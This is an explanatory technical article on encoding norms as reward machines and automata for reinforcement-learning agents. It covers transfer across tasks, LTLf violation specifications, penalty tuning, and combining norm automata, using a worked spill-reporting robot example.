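# Transferring norm automata across tasks and environments

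## What a reward machine is, and what can be carried over when it encodes a norm

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Someone has to write the rule that assigns the reward, which is awkward when the reward depends on past events. For example, a robot that leaves a room has done nothing wrong unless it failed to report a spill there. A reward machine is a way to write such rules. It is a finite automaton, a device with a fixed and usually small number of internal states, that reads high-level events from the environment and outputs the agent's reward. Its internal state tracks what has happened so far, so the reward can depend on the past.

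Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues first proposed reward machines in 2018 and tidied the definitions in *Reward Machines* (2020). Their machines describe tasks, such as fetching coffee. Other researchers have since used them for norms, which are rules about how an agent ought to behave whatever its task. Alechina and Logan, in *Reward Machines and Norms* (2025), give the example of right of way at a junction, which binds a vehicle wherever it is heading. A norm automaton tracks whether such a rule is in force, fulfilled or violated.

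A rule about reporting spills should apply to both a robot that delivers mail and one that empties bins, so it should only need to be written once. But what the mail robot learned under the rule may not help the bin robot. Most transfer experiments with reward machines have moved tasks, rather than norms, from one setting to another, so there is little direct evidence about norms.

### The learning problem

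The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ ≤ 1, which makes later reward count for less when it is below 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

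A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the agent takes a in s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that knows the Q-values of an optimal policy can act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

Q-learning estimates those values without a model of the environment. The agent keeps a table of guesses, and after each step from s to s′ with reward r it corrects one entry:

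Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. The bracket is the gap between the old guess and the new one computed from the latest step. The guesses lead to an optimal policy in the limit, whichever policy produced the experience, provided the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair. An agent with a reward machine can therefore train on counterfactual experience (synthetic examples of what the machine would have output from another of its states). In large environments a neural network replaces the table, and the guarantee no longer holds, though the update keeps the same form.

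### The machine, its labels and the product

Start with a set P of propositions, each naming an event that the agent can detect. A simple reward machine over P consists of

- a finite set of states U, with an initial state u₀ and possibly some terminal states,
- a transition function δᵤ, which takes the current state and the set of events that have just occurred and returns the next state,
- a reward function δᵣ, which takes the same two inputs and returns a number.

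In Toro Icarte and colleagues' general version, δᵣ returns a reward function for the step instead of a number. The simple version is enough for most norms. Alechina and Logan's variant also allows a reward of minus infinity.

A separate labelling function L links the machine to the environment, so this definition doesn't need to mention rooms, coordinates or motors. L takes a step (s, a, s′) and returns the set of propositions true of it. If the machine is in state u, the agent's reward is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)) and the machine moves to δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)). Authors differ on which parts of a step L can use. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) define it over states only. Sending a report is an action, so under their definition the environment state has to record that a report was sent. They concede that a ready-made labelling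 function would be a strong assumption in many real problems, and suggest that something like object detection could supply the labels, leaving norm compliance as a separate problem.

Rewards of this kind are no longer Markovian in the environment state: the same step through the same door may cost something today and nothing tomorrow. They become Markovian again once the agent's state includes the machine's state. The product MDP does exactly this. Its states are pairs ⟨s, u⟩, and its transition probabilities are

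p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

Once the machine reaches a terminal state, it stays there. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original problem with its machine attached, so any algorithm that finds optimal policies for MDPs also finds them here. However, the product can be much larger than the original problem. It has |S| × |U| states, and Alechina and Logan warn that the size of a machine compiled from a temporal-logic formula can, in the worst case, be doubly exponential in the formula's length.

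The best-known example of a reward machine shows why norms need separate treatment. In the office gridworld of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the machine gives a reward of 1 when the agent brings coffee to the office, and ends the episode with no reward if the agent steps on a decoration on the way. "Do not break the decorations" is clearly a norm, but the machine gives it no penalty of its own and repeats it at every stage of the coffee task, so it can't be taken out of the graph and reused for a robot that carries mail.

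### A running example: the unreported spill

An office robot has one norm: it must report a spill before it leaves the room. This example and its numbers are invented for illustration. The events are *spill*, *report* and *leave*. State q0 means no duty is pending, and state q1 means one is. The penalty weight w is the number subtracted from the robot's reward for each violation. The robot takes one action per step, so it cannot report and leave at the same time. The transition function still needs an entry for that combination, and the table treats it as leaving.

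| State | Events in the step | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | no spill, whatever else happens | q0 | 0 |
| q0 | spill, no report, no leaving | q1 | 0 |
| q0 | spill and report | q0 | 0 |
| q0 | spill and leaving | q0 | −w |
| q1 | no report, no leaving | q1 | 0 |
| q1 | report | q0 | 0 |
| q1 | leaving | q0 | −w |

The row for a spill and a departure in the same step required a decision. Alechina and Logan represent a conditional obligation by a condition, an outcome and a deadline, and count it as violated unless the agent brings about the outcome before the deadline holds. If the condition and the deadline arrive together, the agent has no time to act and the norm is violated immediately. That seems fair if the robot knocks over a cup on its way through the door, but less fair if a colleague knocks it over when the robot is already in the doorway. A designer could instead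 output 0 and stay in q0, so that the duty lapses, or move to q1, so that the duty continues after the robot leaves. All of these are defensible readings of the same English sentence, and anyone who reuses the machine also adopts its designer's choice among them.

A second spill in q1 changes nothing, so one report covers both spills. A reward machine cannot encode a norm that requires as many reports as spills, with no upper limit, because it has finitely many states and cannot count without bound.

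The machine returns to q0 after a violation, following *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, which resets the automaton to its initial state when the agent breaks an obligation of this type. Without a reset, the machine would stay in its violation state permanently and could not register the next violation. After the reset, the robot has no remaining duty concerning the old spill, even though it is still on the floor. If the robot ought to go back and report it late, someone has to add that as a separate obligation.

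Suppose the robot is at the door and gets a task reward of 1 for leaving, which ends the episode. Let γ = 0.9 and w = 2, and suppose the robot can report in one step through an intercom by the door. The machine's output adds to the task reward. In ⟨door, q0⟩, leaving is worth 1. In ⟨door, q1⟩, leaving is worth 1 − 2 = −1, while reporting first and leaving next is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the robot reports. Q-learning learns these values gradually. With α = 0.5 and a table of zeros, the entry for leaving from ⟨door, q1⟩ drops to −0.5 after one violation and −0.75 after two, and approaches −1 with more. If the spill can't be seen from the door, a robot that ignored the machine's state would have a single entry for leaving, which would rise on days without a spill and fall on days with one. It could not learn to report only when there is something to report.

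### What might carry over, and what might change

In work on transfer, the source is the task or environment where an agent learned something or a designer specified it, and the target is where they reuse it. The spill example has four candidates for reuse: the automaton graph, the labelling function, the penalty weight, and the Q-values or policy the robot has learned.

These candidates differ a good deal in how specific they are. The survey *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) places Q-values and policies at the low-level end, and rules, advice and subtask definitions at the high-level end. It suggests that low-level knowledge may transfer between closely related tasks, while high-level concepts may also transfer between less similar ones. The automaton graph is among the highest-level kinds of knowledge in this field.

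The same survey lists the ways source and target may differ, including the dynamics, state space, start and goal states, state variables, reward function and available actions. For norms, it helps to regroup these into changes to the task reward, to the layout or dynamics, and to the state and action spaces, and to add changes to the set of norms. Taylor and Stone's scheme would class a new norm as a change to the reward function, which hides the difference between a new task for the robot and a new norm it must follow. Experiments usually vary only some of these. For example, in *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Azran, Danesh and colleagues (2023) keep states and actions fixed and let rewards and dynamics differ between source and target, using reward machines that encode tasks rather than norms.

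Crossing the parts with the changes gives the following table, which rests on the definitions alone and on no experiment.

| | New task reward | Norm added or dropped | New layout or dynamics | New states or actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton graph | holds | the other norms' graphs hold | holds | holds if the same events can still occur |
| Labelling function | holds | may need new events | holds unless it names fixed places | needs rewriting |
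| Penalty weight | may be too small | may clash with the new norm's weight | may be too small | may be too small |
| Learned values, policy | out of date, except values that count violations only | no entries for a new automaton's states | out of date | unusable without a mapping |

The penalty weight needed to enforce the norm depends on the task's reward and layout, even when the arrows in the graph stay the same. With a task reward of 1, the robot at the door reports whenever 1 − w is less than 0.9, so any weight above 0.1 is enough. If the reward for leaving rises to 100, the weight must exceed 10. At the old weight of 2, the robot walks out without reporting, because that is worth 98 and reporting is worth 90. Now suppose the reward is still 1, but someone removes the intercom and reporting takes a ten-step detour. Reporting is then worth about 0.35, so the weight must exceed about 0.65.

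The bottom row is a rare case in which a norm is reused. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan learn a separate Q-function for each norm alongside the one for the task, and choose actions by a weighted sum of them. They point out that one can then disregard a norm within a given environment by setting its weight to 0, and restore it later.

### Measuring transfer when there is a norm

Taylor and Stone describe several measures of whether reuse helped, and the work on reward machines leans on these:

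- *Jumpstart* is the gain in the agent's initial performance in the target, before it has learned anything there.
- *Time to threshold* is the amount of learning the agent needs to reach a set level of performance. The level is somewhat arbitrary, and Azran and colleagues get round this by plotting the time for every threshold and reporting the area under that curve.
- *Transfer ratio* compares the total reward collected over the whole of learning, as areas under the learning curves: r = (area with transfer − area without) / area without.

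Negative transfer occurs when reuse leaves an agent worse off than learning from scratch, and it is common enough to worry about. Azran and colleagues tested agents on a grid task that involved picking up and dropping off passengers whose locations change. Agents given a plain description of the task and no reward machine had a transfer ratio of −1.00, which on Taylor and Stone's formula means they earned almost nothing compared with agents that learned from scratch. Agents that also received the next step of a plan computed on the reward machine had a ratio of 0.14.

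The term "transfer ratio" has more than one definition. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, defines it as the ratio of final performance with transfer to final performance without it. Taylor and Stone caution that adding a constant to every episode's reward changes their version of the ratio. Norms make this problem worse because penalties can push the total reward below zero. If the area under the learning curve is −100 without transfer and −50 with it, the agent has improved, yet their formula gives −0.5. It is safer to compute the ratio on task reward alone.

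But then the measurement leaves out the norm, and putting the penalties back in does not fix that. Say a robot that learns from scratch makes 40 deliveries in its first hundred episodes and leaves 10 spills unreported, while a robot with a transferred policy makes 80 deliveries and leaves 30 unreported. At one point per delivery and a penalty of 1 per unreported spill, the totals are 30 and 50, a transfer ratio of about 0.67. By this measure transfer succeeded, even though the robot with the transferred policy broke the norm three times as often. Transfer scores worse than learning from scratch only if the penalty exceeds 2. Norm violations therefore need to be counted separately, alongside the reward.

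Research on safe reinforcement learning already has measures of this kind. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, study agents constrained by costs rather than norm automata. Each unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, and the agent must keep its expected cost below a threshold. Their *safety jump-start* is how much closer to the threshold an agent with source knowledge begins than one learning from scratch. Their second measure is the difference in the number of interactions each needs to become safe. In simulated navigation tasks, they pre-trained two standard algorithms on the same costs with a different reward, then gave them the target task. Pre-training did not improve safety and in some cases seems to have reduced it, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of adapting to a new reward signal. A robot that has learned to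 report spills while delivering mail could plausibly stop reporting them for the same reason when it is rewarded for emptying bins instead, but an experiment with cost constraints is only weak evidence for this.

Violations can be counted in different ways. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives the agent a compliance function alongside its reward function, with a value of 0 or −1 for each norm at each step, and a corresponding Q-function. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan prove that their most compliant policies minimise the *discounted* number of violations, and at γ = 0.9 a violation fifty steps away counts as about 0.005. An evaluation should count it as 1. It should also record how often the duty arose, since a robot that never enters a room with a spill in it will also have no violations.

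## Stating a norm as an automaton that does not depend on the task

A designer can reuse a norm automaton with a new task only if it does not encode the old task. Designers usually define the norm over events such as *spill*, *report* and *leave*, and put the agent's goals in a separate reward function.

### Two descriptions of one world

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) builds this separation into a "restraining bolt", named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The agent has its own features of the world and its own reward. An authority uses a different set of features to state how the agent should behave. In the paper's example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot knows where it is and where the items and people are, and it earns a reward for each delivery. The authority wants every guest to get exactly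 one drink and one snack, and no minor to get alcohol. Checking this requires knowing who each guest is, how old they are and what they have already received, none of which the robot perceives.

A restraining bolt consists of the authority's features and a list of pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ). Each φᵢ is a formula in LTLf (linear temporal logic on finite traces, a language for conditions on finite histories) or a closely related logic, and rᵢ is a reward. The bolt tracks each formula with an automaton. It passes the agent the automaton's current state and, when the formula is true of the history so far, the reward. The agent never sees the authority's features. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning over the agent's state and the automaton states is enough to find an optimal policy.

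Their proof relies on a condition that may fail when a bolt moves to a new agent. They argue that the next automaton state depends only on the current one and on the new values of the authority's features, so the current values can be ignored. This works only if the current values don't help to predict the next step once the agent's state and the automaton state are known. For example, the authority's sensors may register a dripping pipe that the robot's sensors miss and no automaton state records. A spill is then more likely in the next step, but the robot can't detect the higher risk. The robot may still learn something useful, but the optimality result does not cover this case.

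De Giacomo and colleagues also attached one bolt to two different agents playing Breakout, the video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. One agent could only move the paddle, while the other could also fire straight up. The bolt's formula required them to clear the columns from left to right, and both learned to do so, with different policies. The first had an hour to learn on a wall of 4 by 5 bricks, and the second had five minutes on a wall of 4 by 6. The experiment reused the formula and its automaton, but each agent learned its policy from scratch. The formula encoded a task rather than a norm. De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee that an agent will satisfy its bolt even after training, because an authority can impose requirements that are impossible to meet.

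### Norms as reward machines

Alechina and Logan propose the same division for norms. A reward machine encodes the norm independently of the agents' tasks and makes each agent learn its task in a way consistent with the norm. The designer translates a conditional obligation, with its condition, outcome and deadline, into a fragment of temporal logic, then uses existing techniques to synthesize a reward machine from the formula.

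Their example is Flatland, a railway simulation in which trains try to reach their destinations as soon as possible. Two trains that enter the same stretch of track from opposite directions are in conflict. The norm is that when a train detects a potential conflict, one of the two should turn off beforehand onto a track that still leads to its destination. The machine has four states and reads three events: D (the train detects a conflict ahead), ∗ (it gets stuck in one) and T (it reaches its destination).

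The automaton does not mention any station, so it can be used for any destination. However, T means the train's own target, and the labelling function must be given each new target, so the labels still depend on the task. The norm also binds "one of" two trains, but the three events concern a single train and do not determine which one gives way. Alechina and Logan suggest that agents can learn to follow a norm independently of each other, but they report no experiment with this norm.

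### From a formula to an automaton

LTLf adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- ◇φ means that φ is true at some step, and □φ that it is true at every step.
- φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ becomes true at some step and φ is true at every step before that.
- φ R ψ ("releases") means that ψ stays true up to and including the step where φ becomes true, or to the end if φ never does.

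For every LTLf formula there is a finite automaton that accepts exactly the histories of which the formula is true.

An LTLf formula cannot express "ought". It can only separate some histories from others, so a designer has to choose which histories to describe. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan describe the histories that break the norm. They take the idea from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who analysed an obligation as something whose neglect necessarily brings a sanction. Their normative restraining bolt attaches a penalty to each violation specification, a formula that becomes true exactly when the agent breaks the norm. Unlike the formulas in the original restraining bolt, theirs can also refer to the agent's actions, such as sending a report.

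They cover three kinds of obligation. In the table, β is the trigger, α is what the agent must do or keep true, and δ is the deadline. The office examples are invented.

| Obligation | Office example | Compliance specification | Violation specification | State after a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual | Drive slowly whenever a person is near | □(β → α) | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) | initial state |
| Maintenance | Keep a warning light on from the spill until the cleaner arrives | □(β → (δ R α)) | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) | previous state |
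| Achievement | Report a spill before leaving | □(β → (α R ¬δ)) | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) | initial state |

The spill norm is an achievement obligation, with the violation specification ◇(*spill* ∧ (¬*report* U *leave*)). Its automaton has the two states of the running example and a third, which it enters when the robot breaks the norm. If a spill and a departure happen in the same step, the automaton goes directly to the third state, because ¬*report* U *leave* is true whenever *leave* is true. The penalty for a spill that happens while the robot is in the doorway therefore follows from the standard formula, although it seemed to be a separate decision in the running example. A designer who wants the duty to lapse in that case can write ◇(*spill* ∧ ¬*leave* ∧ (¬*report* U *leave*)) instead.

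Once a history contains a violation, every continuation also contains it, so the compiled automaton could never leave its third state without the reset from the running example. The last column of the table gives the state the automaton returns to after the reset, which for maintenance obligations is the state it was in before the violating step, rather than the initial state. Neufeld and colleagues note that most norms should give automata of manageable size, since the size depends mainly on how many temporal operators the formula has and how deeply they are nested.

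The reset rule also determines what counts as one violation. A robot that leaves a room without reporting commits one, while a robot that keeps its warning light off for five steps while the duty is pending commits five. The maintenance formula requires the light to be on in the same step as the spill. If it is off then, the robot receives one penalty and the automaton returns to its previous state, in which no duty was pending, so the robot can leave the light off without further penalty. Starting the duty one step later avoids this: ◇(*spill* ∧ ◦(¬*cleaner* U ¬*light*)), where ◦ means "at the next step".

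### Exceptions, and duties that follow a violation

Neufeld and colleagues treat a permission as an exception to an obligation and give it its own formula, with a positive reward that cancels the penalty. They tested this on a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. The merchant lost 100 points for cutting wood, but a permission to cut wood when it carried none restored those points. The trained merchant cut wood once.

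Suppose the office robot may leave without reporting during a fire alarm. The formula that pays back the penalty w is

◇(*spill* ∧ ((¬*report* ∧ ¬*leave*) U (*leave* ∧ *alarm*)))

The second ¬*leave* is easy to overlook. Without it, a robot penalized for leaving a spill when there was no alarm could later recover the penalty by leaving another room during an alarm. The two formulas must be transferred together, and if a new task needs a different penalty, the offsetting reward must change by the same amount. If only the penalty were lowered, the robot would earn a net reward for every spill it ignored during a fire drill.

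A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force because the agent violated another norm. In the merchant's world, the first norm forbids entering dangerous areas, with a penalty of 5. The second requires a merchant who is attacked in one to hand over its goods, with a penalty of 120 for refusing. A single formula that demanded both would already be false once the merchant entered a dangerous area, so the second duty would make no difference, but it does when each norm has its own penalty. When the merchant was forced through one dangerous area, it handed over its goods and then avoided a second area that would have given it access to more resources. Neufeld and colleagues note that it would not have avoided the second area without the reset, because the first violation would have made the penalty unavoidable. In all these runs the merchant learned its policy under the norms being tested, so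 the runs test what the specifications can express and do not involve transfer.

The late report from the running example fits the same pattern. If the robot has left without reporting, it must still report before its shift ends:

◇(*spill* ∧ (¬*report* U (*leave* ∧ (¬*report* U *shift_end*))))

This formula contains the whole condition of the first norm, so anyone who changes that norm's deadline for a new building has to change it here as well.

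### Why a reward for compliance transfers badly

The original restraining bolt rewards the agent for satisfying a formula. If the formula is a compliance specification, the agent is also rewarded when the norm is not in force. Neufeld and colleagues prove that as long as the trigger β stays false, the automaton for □(β → φ) is in an accepting state at every step. The agent therefore collects the reward at each of these steps, and in their experiments it moved in cycles to collect more.

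In a worked example on a small map, no size of reward for compliance gives the right behaviour. The merchant earns 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it sells, with γ = 0.9, and the norm forbids cutting wood. The merchant leaves the wood alone only if the reward for compliance exceeds about 103 per step, but unless the reward is below 60, the merchant does better by staying among the bandits until the damage ends the episode.

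In the spill example, each task has a suitable reward, but a reward that suits one task does not carry over to another. Let c be the reward for each step in which the robot has not broken the norm. In the short task, the robot starts at the door, as in the running example, with a reward of 1 for leaving and γ = 0.9. If there is no spill, leaving now is worth 1 + c and staying forever is worth c / (1 − γ) = 10c, so the robot leaves only if c is below about 0.111. If there is an unreported spill, leaving at once is worth 1 and reporting before leaving is worth c + 0.9(1 + c) = 0.9 + 1.9c, so the robot reports only if c is above about 0.053. With c = 0.08, the robot reports the spill and then leaves.

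In the long task, the robot carries parcels across a large building, which takes about a hundred steps. At γ = 0.9, a reward a hundred steps away is discounted to less than 0.00003 of its value, so the designer raises γ to 0.99. The norm, the automaton and the reward for leaving stay the same. When the robot reaches the last door, leaving is worth 1.08 and staying is worth 0.08 / 0.01 = 8, so the robot stays in a clean room indefinitely.

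| | Short task, γ = 0.9 | Long task, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance reward too small: robot leaves spills unreported | below 0.053 | below 0.0050 |
| Compliance reward works | 0.053 to 0.111 | 0.0050 to 0.0101 |
| Compliance reward too large: robot never leaves | above 0.111 | above 0.0101 |
| Penalty for a violation works | above 0.1 | above 0.01 |

The ranges of c that work in the two tasks do not overlap, so no single value works in both. The penalty has no upper limit here because a robot that reports never incurs it, and a penalty of 0.2 works in both tasks.

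An agent can still stall under penalties. In the later experiments of Neufeld and colleagues, every route to the market crossed a dangerous area, and when the ban on dangerous areas was the merchant's only norm, it circled near its home until the episode timed out. The office robot would do the same if the intercom broke, because with a penalty of 2, leaving an unreported spill is worth −1 and staying is worth 0. A compliance reward can make the robot stall even when nobody has spilled anything, but a penalty would make it stall only when it could not finish the task without a violation, which is arguably the right behavior under a strict norm.

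One can also enforce a norm without turning it into a reward. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) look for the policy that does best on the task among those that satisfy a logical constraint, which can include probabilities. Their method has no penalty to set, although their algorithm finds only a local optimum. It also has no automaton to carry over to another task. Automata for their logic are considerably more complex, and Makarova and Abbas leave open whether such automata can be translated into rewards.

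### When the machine fixes one route

Even an automaton with no penalties to tune can be too specific to the setting it was written for. Suppose a designer describes reporting as "go to the intercom by the door, press the button, then leave". In a building where robots report by radio, the automaton would classify a robot that reports correctly as a violator.

Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) study this problem for tasks in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*. They start from a planning domain, which lists abstract actions and what each one requires and brings about. In one of their tasks, an agent must build a bridge, either from wood and iron in a factory or from wood and grass in a toolshed. A machine built from a single plan recognises only one of these routes. Varricchione and colleagues instead compute every partial-order plan, each a set of actions with only the necessary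 ordering constraints, and build one machine that accepts them all.

They prove that an optimal policy for this machine earns at least as much, from every state, as an optimal policy for a machine built from one partial-order plan. That policy earns at least as much as one for a machine built from a single fixed sequence. If the planning domain includes every event the best policy passes through, the permissive machine also allows the agent to reach the goal in the fewest steps. If the domain leaves out grass, for example, the agent may miss the shorter route.

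The experiments used three tasks in a Minecraft-like grid, with ten maps for each task and ten million training steps per agent. The permissive machine led to the highest rewards in all three tasks, followed by single partial-order plans and then by fixed sequences. On one map, where the agent had to fetch gold or a gem, the agent with the permissive machine reached the gem in 60 steps. An agent whose machine prescribed a rope bridge to the gold took 63 steps, and one whose machine prescribed an iron bridge had not completed the task by the end of training. However, agents with the permissive machine learned more slowly, especially in the gold-or-gem task. The number of plans can also grow exponentially with the number of abstract actions.

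Varricchione and colleagues evaluated each agent on the map where it had trained, so they did not test transfer. Their results are still relevant to transfer because the best route varied with the starting position, and a machine with one route built in did badly wherever that route was poor. The machines encoded tasks, and the theorem does not extend to norms. Any route to the goal is acceptable for a task, but accepting more routes for a norm means counting fewer things as violations, and sometimes the authority cares about the route. For example, if the intercom is the only channel that alerts the cleaner, a machine that accepts any report is too permissive.

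### When the machine learns a coincidence

If nobody can write the automaton down, an agent may be able to infer it from experience. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) give an algorithm for this in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts with a guess at the reward machine and acts on it. Whenever an episode's rewards contradict the guess, the algorithm stores its sequence of labels and rewards, then looks for a machine that fits every stored sequence with as few states as possible. The corresponding decision problem is NP-complete, so larger problems call for heuristics. If the algorithm can infer a minimal machine and the episodes are long enough, the agent converges to an optimal policy.

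In one of the paper's examples, the norm is that a car must stop for exactly one time unit at junctions when it is on an ordinary road, and must not stop when it is on a priority road. The car earns a reward of 1 if it reaches its destination without breaking these rules. The paper's method converged within 100,000 training steps, while two baselines earned almost no reward after up to two million. But the learned machine gives a reward only at the destination, so the traffic rules and the trip are part of the same graph. Reusing the rules for a different trip would require separating them from the original trip first.

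The other difficulty is that the source data do not determine how the machine should treat events that never occurred there. Xu and colleagues note in a footnote that several machines can encode the same reward function. These machines agree on all label sequences that the environment can produce but may differ on the rest. Suppose the office robot learns the spill norm in a building where every spill happened in the kitchen, so it saw the label {*spill*, *kitchen*} but never {*spill*} alone. One two-state machine starts the duty at any spill, while another starts it only at spills in the kitchen. Both fit the data perfectly and have the same number of states, so we cannot choose between them by preferring fewer states.

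In a new building with a spill in the corridor, the second machine would give the robot no duty to report it. If a supervisor still penalises the robot for unreported spills, the penalty contradicts the machine, and the algorithm revises the machine. If the transferred machine supplies the rewards, they never contradict it, and the error goes unnoticed.

Norms learned from demonstrations can have the same weakness, whether or not they take the form of automata. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little let an agent watch norm-abiding shoppers in a simulated supermarket. If all shoppers take the same action in a given state, the agent treats it as obligatory. If they differ, it treats the actions it has seen as permitted and all others as forbidden. From 1,000 demonstrations of fetching a basket, it derived an obligatory action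 for 278 of the 349 relevant positions. It then learned the task quickly and without violations, in a setting where every action has its intended effect. Many of these obligations presumably just describe the shortest way to the baskets. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may simply be the best one available, and that norms tied so closely to particular states may not transfer to a supermarket with another layout.

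Scheutz and Little also extract more general obligations by checking which facts have changed between places that all the shoppers pass through. From two full shopping trips, the agent concluded that it must at some point have a basket, put something in it, pay and reach the exit. None of these obligations refers to a position, so they could apply in another shop. But only paying is clearly a norm, and the others look more like steps of the task. Scheutz and Little did not try either kind of obligation in a second supermarket. They suggest letting the agent observe several environments so it can form descriptions that cover them all. For the spill robot, a single episode in the source could rule out the kitchen machine, but only if the robot ignored a spill in the corridor and received the penalty. If it reported the spill, both machines would still fit.

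## Combining the norm automaton with a new task and with other norms

A norm automaton that mentions no task must be combined with a task before an agent can learn from it. The simplest way is to run the norm automaton alongside the task machine without changing either.

### Running the machines in parallel

Each step of the environment goes as follows:

1. The labelling function returns ℓ, the set of events that have just occurred.
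2. The task machine and every norm machine read the same ℓ and move to their next states. Events that a machine does not mention have no effect on it.
3. The agent receives the sum of the machines' outputs.

If the task machine is in state u_T and the norm machines are in states u₁ to uₙ, the joint state is ⟨u_T, u₁, …, uₙ⟩ and the reward is

r = r_T(u_T, ℓ) + r₁(u₁, ℓ) + … + rₙ(uₙ, ℓ)

Neufeld and colleagues combine the norms in a restraining bolt in this way, but their task reward comes directly from the environment instead of from a machine.

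Take a delivery task with two states. In d0 the robot has no parcel, and in d1 it is carrying one. The event *collect* moves the machine from d0 to d1, and *deliver* moves it back and pays 1. Paired with the spill machine and its penalty of 2, this gives four joint states. Some of the transitions are:

| Joint state | Events in the step | Next joint state | Task output | Norm output | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
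| ⟨d0, q0⟩ | collect | ⟨d1, q0⟩ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ⟨d0, q0⟩ | collect and spill | ⟨d1, q1⟩ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ⟨d1, q1⟩ | report | ⟨d1, q0⟩ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ⟨d1, q1⟩ | leave | ⟨d1, q0⟩ | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| ⟨d1, q1⟩ | deliver | ⟨d0, q1⟩ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ⟨d1, q1⟩ | deliver and leave | ⟨d0, q0⟩ | 1 | −2 | −1 |

Each row of this table follows from one row of each machine, so nobody has to write the table by hand. In the fifth row, the robot delivers a parcel in the room with the spill. It receives the reward for the delivery, and the duty to report stays pending.

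Adding the outputs is only one way to compose two machines. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) pairs the states of two reward machines in the same way, but the composed machine outputs 1 when both machines have reached terminal states and 0 otherwise. This suits a team task that is complete when every member has finished their part. The spill machine has no terminal state, so under this rule the robot would never receive a reward, even for a delivery.

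Now suppose the robot moves to emptying bins. The new task machine has three states, for no bins, one bin and two bins emptied, and gives a reward of 5 when the robot tips two bins' worth of rubbish down a chute. The joint machine grows from four states to six. The spill machine keeps its two states, its arrows and its output of −2, and the labelling function still has to detect *spill*, *report* and *leave*. The designer replaces the task machine and adds labels for bins and the chute. The robot's Q-values don't carry over, because it stored them by joint state and the new joint states have no entries. The penalty may also be too small now that the task reward is higher.

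A norm can have a different effect in a new task even if its graph is unchanged. Suppose the chute is in the room with the spill and the episode ends when the robot uses it. The robot can then finish its work with the duty still pending, and it never violates the norm because it never triggers *leave*. The delivery robot could not avoid a violation this way if every delivery took it through a door. A designer could let the episode run until no duty is pending, or treat the end of the episode as leaving, but would only notice the problem by looking at the norm and the new task together.

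### The cost of each extra automaton

Each automaton multiplies the size of the product MDP by its number of states. With 1,000 environment states, the two-state delivery and spill machines give 4,000 product states, and nine more two-state norms bring the total to about two million. The product grows this large because of the number of norms, even though the common kinds of norm compile to only two or three states each.

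Multiplying the state counts often overestimates the size of the product because, as Neufeld and colleagues note, one can leave out combinations of states that the agent can't reach. Punctual obligations, such as driving slowly whenever a person is near, don't enlarge the product at all, however many there are. Each one's automaton has an initial state and a violation state, but the reset immediately sends it back to the initial state, so it only ever occupies one state. Only duties that last beyond one step need memory, and some of these, such as the spill norm and its fire-alarm exception, always become pending and lapse together, so the two norms occupy two joint states instead of four.

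A neural network avoids storing a value for every product state. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld and colleagues give the network a description of the environment and a one-hot code for each automaton, a list with a 1 for the current state and a 0 for every other state. Ten automata with three states each add 30 inputs, whereas the product would multiply the number of states by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The network still has to act well in every combination of states that arises.

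Neufeld and colleagues' experiments with Pac-Man suggest that this can be hard. Pac-Man crosses a maze eating food pellets while avoiding two ghosts, and after eating a power pellet it can eat the ghosts for extra points. A "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts. It conflicts with a higher-priority "hungry" norm, which requires Pac-Man to eat one before its score reaches 100. They trained a separate agent for each set of norms, using two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO, so the experiments tested combinations of norms but not transfer.

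| Norms and algorithm | "Hungry" violations per game | "Vegan" violations per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms, DQN | 0.65 | 3.71 | 84% |
| Vegan, DQN | not in force | 0.01 | 93% |
| Hungry, PPO | 0.06 | not in force | 83% |
| Hungry and vegan, DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% |
| Hungry and vegan, PPO | 0.04 | 1.03 | 82% |

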